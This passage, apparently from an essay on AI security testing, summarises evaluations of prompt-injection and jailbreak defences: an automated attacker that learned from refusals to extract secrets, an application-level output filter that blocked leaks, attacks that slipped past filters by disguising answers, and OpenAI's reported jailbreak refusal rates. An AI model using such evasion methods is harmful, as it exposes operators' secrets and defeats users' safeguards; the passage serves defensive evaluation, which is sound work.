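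*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds and learned from each refusal. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their default safety settings. But a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for secrets that a program can recognise. Dangerous advice would be harder to filter because it has no fixed form to search for, and the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe got past an output filter by disguising the answer.

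Developers now tend to report both kinds of test. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attack in such a set faces the same requests, the most effective one must succeed at least as often as the average, so R_com on those requests would be at least 8.5% for the model without its outer filters. The improvement over the older model could shrink once attackers have time to study the new one. OpenAI's system card for Astra says that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing. Such replays check only that known vulnerabilities are still fixed, but the card also reports new rounds of automated attacks with OpenAI's latest internal attackers.
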